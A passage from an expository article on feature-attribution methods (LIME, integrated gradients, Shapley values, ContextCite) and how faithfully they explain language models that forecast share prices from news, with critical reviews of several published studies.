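Here *f* is the model, *x* the original text, *z* an altered copy, and D a measure of distance. The width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original. The coefficients in *g* are the words' scores. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, and it works on whole articles as well as words. In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a similar linear model over sentences.

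The choice of σ can decide which documents LIME credits. For the three Ostrey documents, with no limit on K, a very small σ makes copies with one document missing count far more than copies with two or three missing, and the scores approach the leave-one-out values of 0, 0 and 0.2. If σ is so large that all eight combinations count equally, the scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which match the Shapley values. However, the fitted model also has a constant of 0.15, so it predicts 0.95 for the full set when the true output is 0.8. This error arises because a straight-line formula cannot exactly describe two documents that each suffice alone.

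Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the model's outputs and showing users the result. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the regression return exact Shapley values. Their weights force the fit to match the model's output when nothing is removed and when everything is removed, which LIME's usual settings don't do. The random removals are another source of uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out, so two runs on the same forecast can give different scores.

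Rough scores can still reveal a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A news model could similarly learn to rely on a wire service's standard footer.

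### Integrated gradients

Removing words one at a time takes a lot of computation when texts are long. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, a method that uses the model's *gradients* instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and software can calculate the gradients for all inputs at once.

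The gradient at the actual input can mislead. Suppose the score rises with good news until it reaches a ceiling. Once there is plenty of good news, a little more changes nothing, so the gradient is zero even though the news produced the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore start from a *baseline*, an input meant to contain no information, and add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x:

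IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In text models, the inputs are the numbers in each word's vector. A word's score is the sum of the attributions for those numbers, and an article's score is the sum of its words' scores.

The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This property is called *completeness*, and it lets the engineer check the arithmetic by comparing the sum with that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the two within 5% of each other, and that a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

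Integrated gradients and Shapley can disagree even on a tiny model. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, the input that ends at 1 is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley gives each input half. They write that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". They had argued for the straight line because it alone treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper offers four other sets of conditions that do single out the method.

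The practical requirements differ a good deal:

| Method | Work for n documents | Access to the model | What stands for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 runs | Output only | A deleted or replaced document |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ runs | Output only | A deleted or replaced document |
| LIME | Often thousands of runs | Output only | Deleted words or documents |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gradients | A baseline vector |

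A fund that rents a language model through an outside company's interface usually can't get the gradients, which rules out integrated gradients.

### What "no news" means

Each of these methods compares the forecast with what the model would have produced without some part of the input, so the engineer has to decide how to represent the missing part. Deleting text can leave an input unlike anything in the training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves an ungrammatical sentence. If the output then changes, the broken grammar may be the cause.

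Placeholders can also cause problems. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for text, which they found worked well, though they acknowledge that it does not correspond to any valid input. Other researchers use special tokens that carry no meaning, such as the padding tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested how neutral these tokens are. At a length of 100 tokens, padding gave an output of 1.12, when the ideal was near zero. Mask tokens, which stand for hidden words during training, gave 0.07 at that length but 1.36 at a length of one token. An "empty" text can therefore produce a substantial forecast, and integrated gradients will measure every word against it.

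A forecasting model that has nearly always received several articles about Ostrey may also behave oddly when it receives none. On the evening when Ostrey is due to report its results, an absence of articles would itself be bad news. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, recommends a baseline, or replacement, that fits the surrounding text and looks like natural data. The library can also average over many replacements.

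For Ostrey, a natural replacement is a routine release that leaves guidance unchanged, with a matching wire story. Suppose the model makes a mildly bullish prediction from any company announcement and gives such a pair 0.25. Ostrey's actual announcement then contributed 0.6 compared with no announcement, but 0.35 compared with a routine one. The second figure isolates the effect of the raised guidance by excluding the effect of Ostrey announcing anything at all.

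The same issue affects a plain weighted sum. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of input *i* is wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Suppose the release has a weight of 0.5 and a sentiment score of 0.8, but Ostrey's releases average 0.7 because companies write them to sound positive. The release contributes 0.4 to the sum, but its SHAP value is 0.05. The SHAP value is the relevant figure for a user who asks why today's forecast differs from the usual one.

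### When inputs move together

Systems that turn articles into numbers face a further choice. Suppose a model takes two inputs, a sentiment score for the company's release and another for the wire's coverage. The two scores usually rise and fall together. When the engineer removes the wire score, she can replace it in either of two ways:

- *Marginal*, or interventional: draw a wire score from the whole archive, whatever today's release score is. This breaks the correlation.
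- *Conditional*, or observational: draw a wire score from days when the release score was similar. This keeps the correlation.

In symbols, with x_S for the known inputs and X for a random day's inputs:

marginal v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
conditional v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree if the inputs are independent, but otherwise they can differ sharply. Suppose the model is f = 0.6 × release score, so it ignores the wire score. Suppose also that both scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and the same spread, that their correlation is 0.9, and that both equal 1 today. Marginal Shapley values give the release 0.6 and the wire 0. In the conditional version, knowing only the wire score implies an expected release score of 0.9, and so a forecast of 0.54. The wire gets half of this, 0.27, and the release gets 0.33, so the wire receives almost half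 the credit even though the model never uses it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference.

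Defenders of the conditional version reply that the marginal version runs the model on "impossible data points". In the Ostrey case, one would be a positive release paired with a negative wire rewrite of it. Few such cases appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both versions, because the conditional one also needs an extra model of how the inputs relate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that marginal values are much simpler to estimate. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but then assumed independent inputs to make it easier to compute, so a score labelled "SHAP" may be conditional or marginal.

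Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose, and tested this with two examples. In the first, loan applicants changed the features that each version ranked highest. Following the marginal ranking lowered their predicted risk of default much faster, because it pointed to features that the model used. In the second, the aim was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking found more of these genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had not used.

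For tracing a forecast, this largely settles the dispute. Someone asking whether the wire story changed the output should break the correlation, because the conditional version can credit a story that never reached the model. Keeping the correlation makes sense when the question is which kinds of news carry information about Ostrey's prospects. Breaking it can still create impossible inputs, but the engineer can reduce this problem by removing or replacing the release and its rewrite together.

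Training creates another problem with near-copies. If the release and wire scores are almost identical, a model with weights of 0.6 and 0 makes nearly the same forecasts as one with weights of 0 and 0.6. Small accidents in the training data may determine which model the engineer gets. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For such a pair, they write, the ranking reduces to a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over many models. A computer has checked their proofs, which rules out logical errors but does not show that their definitions suit a particular use. The averaged ranking also describes a group of models rather than the single model whose forecast the fund traded on.

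An input can affect a forecast even if it has no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts whether Ostrey will beat the market. Articles about Ostrey sound more cheerful on days when all financial news is cheerful, so the model subtracts the average tone of other companies' news. That average has no statistical link to whether Ostrey beats the market, but subtracting it makes the Ostrey score more accurate. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero importance. This is correct as a description of what the model used, but a reader who takes it as a sign that the general mood predicts Ostrey's performance will be wrong.

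### What the scores cannot reveal

Methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even a well-chosen method can fail badly to give reliable information about the model. They posted the paper as a preprint in 2022, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2024.

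Their theorem concerns using attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input, such as whether the forecast would rise if the input rose a little, or whether the model ignores the input. It covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, inferences from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

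When a model has only one input, a complete method's attribution depends only on the forecasts at the baseline and at the input's actual value, so it doesn't show how a small change in the input would affect the forecast. Suppose two models score Ostrey according to how far it raises its guidance, and on Wednesday it raises guidance by 10%. Both models forecast 0 for no change and 0.6 for a 10% rise. The first model's forecast climbs steadily and keeps climbing past 10%. The second's peaks at 0.8 for an 8% rise and is falling by 10%, as it might if very large increases looked doubtful. With "no change" as the baseline, a complete method has to attribute 0.6 to the input in both models, because there is no other input to share the credit. But a slightly larger increase in guidance would raise the first model's forecast and lower the second's.

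With more inputs, a method could in principle give the two models different scores by dividing credit differently among the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients cannot do this for models that are sums of one-input terms, because linearity makes them score each input by its own term alone. Scores measured from a baseline very close to the real input would reveal the slope, but they would no longer explain the whole forecast.

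SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what a user can't learn from them as a result. Some summaries overstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail, not that they fail on every model. A user who knows that a model is a plain weighted sum can easily read its slopes from the scores.

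Bilodeau and colleagues also state the result for inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover articles, which are either in the prompt or not. But Shapley values lose similar information in that case. Suppose a second Ostrey model in which the three documents add 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to the score. Its Shapley values are the same as those of the original model, where P and W were substitutes. Deleting the release lowers the second model's score to 0.5 but leaves the original's at 0.8, so the Shapley values alone can't show whether a deletion would change the score.

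Bilodeau and colleagues' advice is to define the task first and then evaluate the model repeatedly on inputs that bear on it. They found that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. With three documents, eight runs cover every possible combination, and the engineer can answer her questions about the original Ostrey model by subtraction:

- Would the forecast have changed if Ostrey's release had failed to arrive? v(P, W, A) − v(W, A) = 0.
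- Would it have changed if the guidance news had not arrived in any form? v(P, W, A) − v(A) = 0.6.
- Would the wire story have been enough without the release or the analyst's note? v(W) = 0.6, so it would have supplied three-quarters of the score.

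## Attributions in models that forecast prices from news

The engineer could try every combination because there were only three documents. A working system may read more than a hundred articles for one forecast, so researchers who build such systems usually publish attribution scores and give some reason to believe them. Some rerun the forecast without the articles in question. Others point out that the top-ranked words make economic sense, which is much weaker evidence.

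### Removing articles until the forecast changes

Karaoglu and Gowda tested the pipeline that earlier turned Ostrey's release into a forecast. They built 480 cases by combining 20 US-listed companies, six forecast windows of 1 to 31 days, and four start dates between April 2025 and January 2026. In each case the pipeline predicted whether the share price would rise, fall or stay within a neutral band, which was wider for volatile shares and longer windows. They tuned the pipeline on 12 companies and kept the other eight for the final test, which included 192 cases and 25,200 articles, about 131 per case.

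The forecasts were poor. The price stayed within the neutral band in 48.4% of the test cases, so always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate than using any of the five language models the researchers tried as the sentiment scorer. FinGPT was right in 38.0% of cases, RoBERTa (the model they propose) in 37.5% and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.2%. The models could recognise sentiment well enough. FinBERT, a language model adapted to finance, correctly labelled 97% of the financial sentences on which human annotators all agreed, but only 35.9% of its forecasts were right.

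The pipeline's explanations start from the article weights in the formula given earlier. The horizon factor in that formula rests partly on assumptions that the researchers made in advance. They assigned each type of event an expected reaction time, such as one day for guidance and two to five days for a lawsuit. The factor is

horizon = exp(−(t − W/2)² / 2σ²)

where t is the day on which the reaction should come, W is the length of the forecast window, and σ is W/2 or 3, whichever is larger. If Ostrey's guidance comes out just before the window opens, t is 1. The factor is then 0.99 for a three-day forecast and 0.65 for a 31-day forecast, before the program blends in a second, slower reaction time. An explanation that gives the release less weight in the monthly forecast is therefore repeating the researchers' assumption. The model has not learned anything about how long guidance matters.

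The program then calculates how much each article favours the winning label over the runner-up:

contribution = weight × (score for winner − score for runner-up) / total weight

Suppose the release has a weight of 1.5, a bullish score of 0.8 and a neutral score of 0.3. The analyst's note has a weight of 0.5, a bullish score of 0.5 and a neutral score of 0.4. The release contributes 0.375 and the note 0.025 to the 0.40 lead of "bullish" over "neutral".

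However, the forecast depends on thresholds, not on this lead. It is positive only if the combined bullish score is at least 0.56, and here the score is 0.725. If the engineer deletes the release, the bullish score falls to the note's 0.5 and the forecast is no longer positive, even though "bullish" still leads. It becomes neutral if the note's bearish score is below 0.26. At 0.26 or above it becomes negative, because the researchers set a much lower threshold for bad news. She could not have predicted either change from the contributions alone.

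Karaoglu and Gowda therefore also calculate a *flip set* by removing the articles that support the winning label, most influential first, until the prediction changes. All 192 predictions eventually changed, after a median of 10 removals and a mean of 18.3. One removal was enough in 20 cases (10.4%), while 92 cases took more than ten.

This is a real deletion test, because the program recalculates the forecast without the articles. But the size of a flip set is hard to interpret. The program removes articles in a fixed order, so a smaller set might also have changed the prediction, and the reported size is an upper limit on the number of articles needed. The program also detects duplicates only by headline, so ten articles may be ten versions of one announcement. In 187 of the 192 cases, more than 60% of the articles came from a single source. Removing whole groups of copies would show how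 many independent stories support a forecast.

The pipeline also uses LIME to highlight words in the most influential articles. These highlights explain the sentiment score of a single article, and the flip sets don't test them.

### What the evidence rating may be measuring

The program also rates the evidence behind each prediction by counting how many of six warning flags apply: too few articles, too much weight on a few of them, a small gap between the top two labels, too many articles from one source, a small flip set, and gaps in the period covered. The rating is HIGH with at most one flag, MEDIUM with two, and LOW with three or more.

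Accuracy was 49.4% for cases rated HIGH, 28.9% for MEDIUM and 26.3% for LOW. Karaoglu and Gowda conclude that the rating separates trustworthy predictions from unreliable ones. The percentages are consistent with 41 correct predictions out of 83 HIGH cases, 26 out of 90 MEDIUM cases and 5 out of 19 LOW cases.

Two of the flags never appeared, and the flag for a single dominant source appeared in 97.4% of cases, so a HIGH rating nearly always meant that none of the remaining three flags had appeared. In 125 cases, the program also skipped the check on the gap between labels, and a skipped check can't lower a rating.

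The rating may partly reflect which label the program predicted. The published scores for RoBERTa imply these counts:

| Prediction | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88 | 47 (53%) |
| Positive | 34 | 16 (47%) |
| Negative | 70 | 9 (13%) |

Neutral predictions were right 53% of the time, and predictions of a rise or fall only 24% of the time. Any rating that gives higher scores to neutral predictions will therefore look informative, even if it carries no information about the evidence. About 72 of the HIGH group's 83 predictions would have to be neutral to explain all of its accuracy, which is a high share, but a smaller excess of neutral predictions could explain part of the gap. A shortage of negative predictions in the HIGH group would have a similar effect.

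The program was right in 62.5% of the Coca-Cola cases, its best result for any sector, which Karaoglu and Gowda attribute largely to frequent neutral predictions. Always answering "neutral" would have scored the same, because that was the correct answer in 15 of the 24 cases.

Comparing HIGH and lower-rated cases separately for each predicted label would settle the question, but Karaoglu and Gowda don't report that comparison. It would need more data than they have, because the 192 cases come from only 32 combinations of company and start date, and the six windows for each combination share much of their news.

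Finally, a Llama model running on the researchers' own computer summarizes the evidence for each prediction, using the influential articles, the flags and the attribution scores. The researchers generated five summaries for each of 30 cases, and an automatic check found no invented content in any of the 150. Summaries of the same case had a mean similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical, and the lowest similarity was 0.755. A user who asks twice will therefore get much the same account, but it may not be faithful, since a model could repeat the same wrong explanation every time.

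### Dividing credit between the numbers and the text

Other researchers have studied company announcements directly. A press release about quarterly results contains an earnings figure and several pages of text, and investors may react to either. The *earnings surprise* is the reported earnings minus the analysts' consensus forecast.

Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns*, collected 138,676 earnings press releases from 2005 to 2023. (This is a different Wu from the one who worked on BloombergGPT.) They used FinBERT to convert each release into a vector of 768 numbers. They then trained a regression on one year's vectors and share returns, and used it to predict the announcement-day return for each release in the next year. They fitted a second regression to 134,354 announcements, with the earnings surprise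 and this predicted return, the text score, as its two inputs.

The surprise alone explained 3.3% of the variation in returns (R-squared), and adding the text score raised this to 4.4%. Measured by mean absolute SHAP values, the surprise received 48% of the attribution and the text 52%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the text is as informative as the surprise.

These percentages divide up the movement of the model's predictions, and the predictions leave more than 95% of the variation in returns unexplained. The text's share also depended heavily on how the researchers turned words into numbers:

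| Method of converting the text | Text's share of SHAP | R-squared with the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Topics learned from press releases | 15% | 3.3% |
| Topics learned from the *Wall Street Journal* | 19% | 3.4% |
| MPNET, a general language model | 33% | 3.5% |
| BERT, a general language model | 46% | 4.0% |
| FinBERT | 52% | 4.4% |

The press releases were the same in every row, so a low share can mean that the conversion lost the useful content. The first row therefore does not show that the wording of press releases hardly matters.

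Even for the FinBERT model, the ranking of the surprise and the text score depends on the measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in the surprise raises the predicted return by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the text score, so the surprise matters more by this measure. Mean absolute SHAP values rank the text score higher because they give less weight to extreme cases, and a few very large surprises account for much of the surprise's standard deviation.

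None of this identifies a sentence in the release, so Wu and colleagues also scored each token by multiplying its FinBERT vector by the regression weights. The text score is based on the average of the token vectors, so the token scores sum to it, up to a constant factor. But FinBERT also uses the surrounding words to build each token's vector. The vector for "guidance" in Ostrey's release contains information about "raised", and deleting "raised" would change the score for "guidance". A token's score is therefore its contribution to the sum, which can differ from how much the prediction would change if the word were removed.

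The attributions also cover only the start of a release. Wu and colleagues passed the first 512 tokens to FinBERT, while the average release had about 10,000 characters, so the model typically received roughly the first quarter. If Ostrey's cautious sentence about European orders came near the end, it could not have affected this model's prediction.

Siano (2025), in *The News in Earnings Announcement Disclosures*, used more of the text and trained the language model itself, RoBERTa, to predict returns. He split long releases into overlapping pieces of up to 512 tokens, had the model make a prediction from each piece and averaged the predictions. The target was the share's *abnormal return* (the part that the general market does not account for) over the announcement day and the next day.

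Siano reports that this text measure explained three times as much variation in returns as a set of measures based on word lists and older machine-learning methods. The text measure alone had an R-squared of 14.3% on 27,853 announcements from 2021 to 2023, which postdate RoBERTa's original training. Adding it to the other machine-learning measures of text and financial results raised their R-squared from 11.8% to 17.8%. These figures are much higher than those of Wu and colleagues, but the two studies differ in their samples, return measures and training, so it's unclear which of these differences mattered.

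Siano also found that most of the news came from text that describes numbers, from the beginning of the release and from new content. For individual releases, Siano used SHAP to mark the most influential words and published three examples:

- Microsoft, July 2016. The model predicted an abnormal return of 2.5% and the actual figure was 3.5%. The marked sentences covered money returned to shareholders, growth in Office revenue and the tax rate.
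- BlackRock, January 2019. The prediction was 0.6% and the result 1.9%. The sentences covered revenue growth, a restructuring charge and new money from clients.
- Lululemon, March 2020. The prediction was −1.6% and the result −4.7%. The company had closed its shops in several countries and declined to give guidance because of the pandemic.

The examples come without a deletion test, so they don't show whether the predictions depended on the marked words. The words marked in the Lululemon example seem plausible, because almost anyone would expect shop closures to hurt a clothing company. But the same release would have contained other bad news, and the prediction might have been just as low without the marked words.

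### Phrases behind volatility forecasts

*Realised Volatility Forecasting* (Rahimikia, Zohren and Poon, 2021; last revised September 2026) presents a model that forecasts how much a share price will move the next day, regardless of direction. The model takes Dow Jones Newswires headlines for 23 stocks as input. Filters scan every sequence of one, two or three words, and each filter passes on only its strongest response. A final layer combines these responses into a forecast.

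The model using news alone did worse than a standard method based on past volatility. Even the version with the lowest average squared error was about 11% worse. Averaging the two forecasts helped, and the best combination reduced the average squared error by about 4% compared with past volatility alone. The headlines therefore seem to contain some useful information, although Rahimikia and colleagues note that averaging forecasts can itself improve accuracy.

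One study applied SHAP only to the final layer and then traced each filter's response back to the words that triggered it. This avoids a problem with applying SHAP to the whole model, which can give high scores to the blank positions the program adds to short inputs. The resulting scores explain how the final layer used the filters, but they don't measure how the prediction would change if a phrase were left out, since the filter might then respond almost as strongly to another phrase.

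For each forecast, the researchers kept the five phrases with the highest absolute scores. They listed the phrases that appeared in a top five for at least 13 of the 23 stocks when the input was company news, or at least 20 when it was general market news. The company-news list contains many analyst recommendations and earnings terms, such as "overweight from neutral" and "earnings call". The general-news list includes Donald Trump, the Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, inflation and GDP.

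A phrase could qualify easily, because it counted for a stock if it appeared just once among that stock's roughly 8,000 top-five places over the 1,604-day test period. Phrases that are very common in financial headlines had many more chances to qualify than rare ones, so the list partly reflects how often Dow Jones uses each phrase.

The general-news list also includes William G. Kaelin, a physician-scientist with a Nobel Prize, and Reinhard Genzel, an astrophysicist. Rahimikia and colleagues take these names as a sign that explanation methods make mistakes. That may be right, but the method could also be correct that the model responds to these names. The model may have learned to do so because a scientist's name happened to appear in the headlines before a few volatile days. Deleting the name from those headlines and rerunning the forecast would help show which explanation is right.

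### Why sensible words prove little

Rahimikia and colleagues accept the phrases about analysts and the Federal Reserve because they fit economic theory, and doubt those about scientists because they don't. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it reflects how the model works. By this standard, they would reject a faithful explanation of a model that relies on unexpected words and accept an unfaithful one that happened to name economically sensible words.

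Wu and colleagues make a similar argument. They took the five most positive and five most negative tokens from each release and used GPT-4o to sort them into topics. The topics FinBERT favoured resembled those from a simpler topic model, and the researchers read this as evidence that FinBERT is explainable. They also see signs of "self-serving bias", in which managers credit good results to the company and blame bad ones on outside conditions.

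GPT-4o categorised only about a fifth of the tokens, and the researchers dropped the rest. Among the remaining FinBERT tokens, those about financial performance were mostly positive (16.1% of all classified tokens, against 6.8% negative). Those about the market and the economy were more often negative (7.9%, against 5.2% positive). But tokens about the company's sector, which is also an outside condition, were slightly more often positive (6.8%, against 6.3% negative). The pattern is weaker than the interpretation suggests, and the researchers report no test of whether the tokens affected the predictions.

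Words that make economic sense are also common in this kind of text. Someone who picked words at random from Ostrey's release, ignoring "the" and "and", would soon have "guidance", "orders", "revenue" and "growth". The words an attribution method picks should make more economic sense than such a random list before anyone treats that sense as evidence. Readers are poor judges of the difference because they know in advance which words ought to matter.

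A sensible list of influential words does not guarantee that a model is accurate. In *Fine-Tuning and Explaining FinBERT for Sector-Specific Financial News*, Cristescu, Brândaș and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model on headlines that VADER, a general-purpose sentiment dictionary, had labelled automatically. SHAP ranked "gains", "growth" and "earnings" as the main positive words and "losses" and "tariffs" as the main negative ones, but the model did not label headlines well.

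Cristescu and colleagues found that training on VADER's labels instead of human annotators' labels lowered accuracy by 21%. The two models' SHAP word rankings had a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The low correlation means that the models learned to rely on different words. SHAP may still have described each model accurately. A reader who saw only the first list, with its "gains" and "losses", would have no reason to suspect a problem with the labels.

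### Deletion curves

Cristescu and colleagues also directly tested attributions for financial news. They collected 1,500 US headlines from the first half of 2025, covering ten industry sectors, and labelled them by hand as positive, negative or neutral. They trained FinBERT further on part of this set and compared three ways of explaining its labels: LIME, integrated gradients and attention rollout, which combines the model's attention weights.

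For each method, they deleted words from the headline in order of importance and recorded the drop in the probability of the original label. If the method has found the words that matter, the probability should fall quickly. The usual summary is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. In one common form it is the average drop over the first K deletions:

AOPC = (1/K) × Σ from k = 1 to K of [p(x) − p(x without its top k words)]

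Here p is the probability of the original label, and researchers average the result over many texts.

Suppose a model gives the headline "Ostrey raises guidance after strong orders" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One method ranks "raises", "strong" and "guidance" highest, and deleting them in turn lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25. The drops from 0.90 are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.65, and their average, the AOPC, is 0.50. Another method ranks "after", "orders" and "raises" highest. Deleting "after" leaves the probability at 0.90, and deleting the other two in turn lowers it to 0.80 and 0.50, so the AOPC is 0.17.

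In the audit, LIME scored 0.365, integrated gradients 0.222 and attention rollout 0.116, and all the differences were statistically significant. LIME is therefore the best of the three for finding which words in a headline affected this model's label.

LIME had an advantage over integrated gradients because it scores words the same way AOPC tests those scores, by deleting words and measuring the change in output. Part of each drop in output may also come from the broken grammar that deletion leaves behind. Deleting words in random order provides a baseline that helps account for this. Attention rollout's AOPC of 0.116 would be better than chance if random deletions produced 0.03, but not if they also produced 0.116.

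Repetition is also a problem here, as it is for leave-one-out. A method that correctly ranks a word first gets no credit at that step if another word in the headline is enough to produce the same label. Full articles contain far more repetition than headlines, so the ranking of methods may not hold for them.

Cristescu and colleagues mention some alternatives. *Comprehensiveness* measures the drop when the highlighted words are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how well the model does with those words alone. Another test, ROAR, also deletes the top-ranked words from the training texts and trains a new model on what remains, so that the model isn't tested on damaged text unlike anything in its training. But the new model may learn to use other clues, so the test is less informative about what the original model used.

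The audit concerns sentiment labels, not prices. Cristescu and colleagues found no significant evidence that the resulting sentiment scores predicted the next day's returns, so the word scores could be faithful to the sentiment model without explaining the price.

### Random weights and planted words

A method can also produce convincing highlights that don't depend on anything the model has learned. To check for this, an engineer can replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and recalculate the attributions. If "guidance" and "orders" still score highest for the Ostrey release, the method probably favoured them for some other reason, such as their rarity or their position in the text.

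Researchers can apply the same idea to the outcomes by shuffling the returns in the training data, so that each press release has the return of some other release, and then repeating the whole analysis. This would be a useful comparison for the topic analysis by Wu and colleagues. Press releases about earnings are full of words about financial performance, so a model trained on shuffled returns might produce many of the same topics. Only the difference between the real and shuffled results would then be evidence of what the model had learned about returns.

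Passing these tests shows only that the scores depend on the training, and they could still depend on it in a misleading way.

Planted signals are a stricter test because the researcher knows the right answer. For example, she could invent a word, "Velmar", and insert it into some of the training headlines, always with a positive label. She would use headlines of every kind so that no other word gives the same information. After training, she adds "Velmar" to new headlines and checks that the model classifies them as positive. A faithful method should then rank "Velmar" near the top. A method fails the test if it ranks "growth" higher because "growth" usually matters.

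The check in the middle is essential because if the model ignored "Velmar" during training, a low score for the word would be correct. A method that finds one invented word may still miss a signal that depends on a combination, such as raised guidance and the departure of the chief financial officer in the same release.

When researchers don't know the correct attribution, they sometimes compare methods with one another. Krishna and colleagues found that methods often disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't always mean that a method is wrong, since methods such as leave-one-out and the Shapley value measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are right, especially when they rely on the same kind of deletion, because they can share the same error.

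| Test | What the researcher changes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Removes the top-ranked words | Whether broken text or repetition affected the result |
| Random weights | Replaces what the model learned | Whether the scores are right, since they need only change |
| Planted signal | Adds a clue with a known effect | Whether the method finds subtler clues |
| Agreement | Swaps the attribution method | Whether the methods share an error |

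### The dispute over attention weights

Attention rollout came last in the headline audit, and researchers had already argued about attention for years. Attention weights determine how much a language model draws on each word when it processes another. They are easy to display, and for a time many researchers presented them as explanations.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that neither set of weights could then be called the reason for the prediction.

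Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each prediction, and that a trained model might not arrive at such weights. They found that learned attention weights were useful for prediction in a simpler model on some tasks. They also argued that attention's value as an explanation depends on whether a user wants one possible explanation or the only true one.

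Both papers mostly concern an older kind of network than FinBERT. Cristescu and colleagues cite both to support the view that attention alone is not an explanation, although Wiegreffe and Pinter argued against rejecting attention outright. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that, for this model and these headlines, attention rollout identified influential words less well than the other two methods.

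### What supervisors ask for

Cristescu and colleagues write that financial institutions increasingly require justifications they can test. Supervisors have mostly addressed this through rules on *model risk*, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, told banks to have people with some independence from a model's developers examine its design, monitor its use and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes.

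Reviewers of an Ostrey model could use a flip set or a deletion curve, because they can rerun either one themselves. Three highlighted press releases would give them much less to check.

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in *Managing explanations* (2025) that many rules on model risk require explainability only implicitly, and that complex AI models make such requirements hard to meet. It also warned that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors could accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the firm assesses and manages the risks. That trade-off would be hard to justify for Karaoglu and Gowda's pipeline or the news-only volatility model, since both performed worse than their baselines.

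## Experiments that remove or alter the documents

Rerunning a forecast without some of its articles also works when a large language model reads the articles directly. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches for documents related to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. An engineer can test whether a document affected the answer by deleting it from the prompt or changing a fact in it, and the two edits can give opposite results.

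### Random deletions with ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for prompts with dozens or hundreds of sentences, where nobody could test every combination. The model first writes its response from the full context. The method then keeps that response fixed and measures how probable it would have been with parts of the context missing:

1. Split the context into sources, usually single sentences.
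2. Make a reduced context by keeping or dropping each sentence at random, with equal probability. Do this at least 32 times.
3. For each reduced context, compute the probability p that the model would write the original response.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), its *logit*. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which makes it easier to fit with a sum.
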